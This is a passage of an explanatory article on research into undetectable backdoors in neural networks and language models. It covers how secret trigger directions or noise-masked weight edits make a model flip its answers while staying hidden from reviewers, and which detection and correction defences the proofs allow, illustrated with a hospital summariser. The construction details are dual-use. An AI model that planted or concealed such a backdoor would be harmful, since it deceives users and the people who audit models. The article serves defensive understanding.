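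The attacker changes only the random numbers in this procedure. They pick a secret list k and draw each g so that g · k is extremely close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by almost exactly an odd number of half-turns, which reverses its sign. For example, if g · x + b is 0.1, the unit gives cos(0.2π) ≈ 0.81. If g · k is 2.5, the altered input gives cos(5.2π) ≈ −0.81. Every unit's sign reverses, so the total's sign does too, and the answer flips.

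The weights look like ordinary random numbers to a reviewer. Detecting the hidden direction k in them is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the same problems being hard, so a scanner that found this backdoor would also break that cryptography. The paper's second construction covers networks with one hidden layer of another common type of unit.

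These backdoors have weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can subtract one from the other to obtain k, which works on every other input. A customer who commissions a model could also supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them, but the hospital cannot do that because it downloads a finished file.

The proof shows that nobody can see the backdoor, but not that the backdoor gives its owner an advantage over everyone else. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that somebody without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better than the attacker's.

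### Extensions to deeper networks

Bogdanov and colleagues closed that gap for networks with many layers, provided that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The backdoor's owner knows a list of numbers, z, that the first layer compresses almost to nothing, so the model treats x and x + z as nearly the same input. Clean models also have such pairs, but nobody can find good ones efficiently. Even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. If the first layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the detection rate can exceed the false-positive rate by at most roughly √(100/10,000), or 10 percentage points, ignoring logarithmic factors.

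*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a kind of model that hospitals are more likely to encounter, an image classifier that someone else has already trained. The attack makes small changes to the last layers and covers them with random noise. Telling the result from a copy with harmless noise is as hard as sparse PCA, the problem of detecting whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in an unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked more than 93% of the time. Across the paper's tests, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is guessing.

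The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy, not with the original. If the hospital had the original file, comparing the two files would show that somebody had added noise to the weights, though not whether the noise hid anything. The hospital could reject the altered file for that reason alone. The attack also reduced accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and a test against the original would reveal a loss at the upper end of that range.

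One result does cover language models. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) proves white-box undetectability if the honest training procedure itself ends with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these constructions far from practical. A reviewer would have good reason to refuse a model in that form, since its publisher would have deliberately made it impossible to inspect.

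### What the proofs mean for ordinary language models

Together these results rule out a scanner that can certify every possible model as clean. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves from statistics alone that no detector can work against all attackers without some assumption about what the attacker does, except when the set of possible data values is very small. The paper adds that detectors can still succeed in specific scenarios.

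The proofs show that an attacker can build a hidden backdoor in a particular kind of model, not that every backdoor is hidden. Most published language-model backdoors come from ordinary training on poisoned examples, with no cryptographic disguise. Microsoft's scanner, which found 36 of 41 fixed-reply backdoors, therefore doesn't contradict any theorem. The white-box theorem for random features also can't explain a scanner's failure on the hospital's 24-billion-weight summariser, because developers train every layer of such a model instead of leaving one random.

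*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a defender with enough labelled examples can recover any backdoor rule planted by poisoning training data. A model with a working backdoor has learned a rule that separates triggered inputs from normal ones. If the attacker taught it that rule only by labelling examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn.

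Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, both the attacker and the defender became more successful as the number of examples grew. When the trigger depended on a secret that made the rule a recognised hard problem in cryptography, the defender could not recover it, but the attacker could not plant it either.

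The hospital would have difficulty getting the examples. SilentCall's backdoor needed at least 750 poisoned conversations. If a backdoor in the medical fine-tune needed as many, and four letters a year set it off, the hospital would take almost 190 years to collect that number. Staff who knew of five affected letters would probably notice the drug they had in common, but they would first have to know that something was wrong. The theorem covers working out the trigger from known cases, not discovering that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, as the volunteer who compressed the file could have done.

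### Judging one input at a time

A hospital does not have to certify the whole model if it can recognise a letter containing the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) analysed this easier task as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses an honest model, and a trigger is then drawn at random. The attacker builds a second model that answers differently on the trigger but differs from the honest model on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which pair it received.

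One defence is to train several new models, each on a small sample of the suspect model's answers. Triggered inputs are so rare that most samples contain none, so the new models learn the normal behaviour. The defender rejects an input if most of the new models answer it differently from the suspect model. The reference model that Haselhorst and colleagues trained on ordinary prompts also relies on triggered inputs being rare.

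With unlimited computing time, the defender can win almost every game only if ε is far below 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that models of this type can label in every possible combination. For the allergy backdoor, ε is 4 in 20,000, or 1 in 5,000, so d would have to be far below 5,000. A language model with billions of weights has a far larger d, so the guarantee does not cover the hospital's model, although the method might still work on it.

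Limited computing time makes the defender's task harder. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for every type of model that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. They also proved that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence exists for general circuits of moderate size. In the second proof, the attacker changes a random-looking function's answer to one input, then obfuscates the function to hide which input was changed. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a construction, but they consider it much more plausible that a trained model is obscure in a looser sense.

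Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are easier to defend. If all inputs are equally likely, a rare trigger has to sit at the end of a long series, so the defender can count the questions each input goes through and reject any input that goes through unusually many. A hospital could add this check to a small triage tree in minutes, but a language model has no comparable series of questions to count.

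### Correcting answers without inspecting the model

The 2022 paper also offers a defence that does not require finding the backdoor. The user adds random noise to the input several times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the answers. If the answers lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, then two inputs at distance D get averages that differ by at most about 3.84 D/σ. This bound holds for any model, even one built by an attacker. To move the average by 0.5, an attacker has to change the input by at least 0.13σ.

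More noise gives more protection but makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level σ can plan a larger change. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) describe a more serious weakness in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. An attacker who targets one input can corrupt the answers for everything near it, which makes the average wrong too. The bound doesn't prevent this because it guarantees only that similar inputs get similar answers, not that those answers are right.

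The hospital could do something roughly equivalent by having another model reword each letter before the summariser reads it. Rewording would probably break a signature hidden in the text, though an attacker can add error-correcting codes so that the trigger survives small changes. Rewording would not affect a trigger that is a drug's name, because any accurate rewording has to keep the name.

The 2024 paper avoids the input's neighbourhood by asking about random inputs far away from it. Its simplest example is a program that adds numbers, wrapping round at 1,000, and gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, say 400, and asks for 7 + 400 = 407, then 5 − 400 = 605, then 407 + 605 = 12. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this 101 times with new random numbers and taking the most common answer reduces the chance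 of error to about 1% or less. The user does not need to know which inputs the program gets wrong.

The same approach can clean up a suspect model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. For a linear function, the user queries the model at random points on a straight line through the input of interest, extrapolates from the answers to that input, and takes the median of several attempts. The basic theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a known region, and that for almost all of them the model's error is at most 1/(20n) of the error the user will accept, where n is the number of input values. For a risk score based on 20 blood values, a hospital that accepts a final error of up to 4 points would need a model accurate to within 0.01 points on nearly every patient. Blood values are also not spread evenly, and with only 20 of them the hospital could fit its own score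 from its records. Other versions cover polynomials and some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. A correct summary of a patient's letter follows no such formula, so these methods cannot restore an allergy that the model left out.
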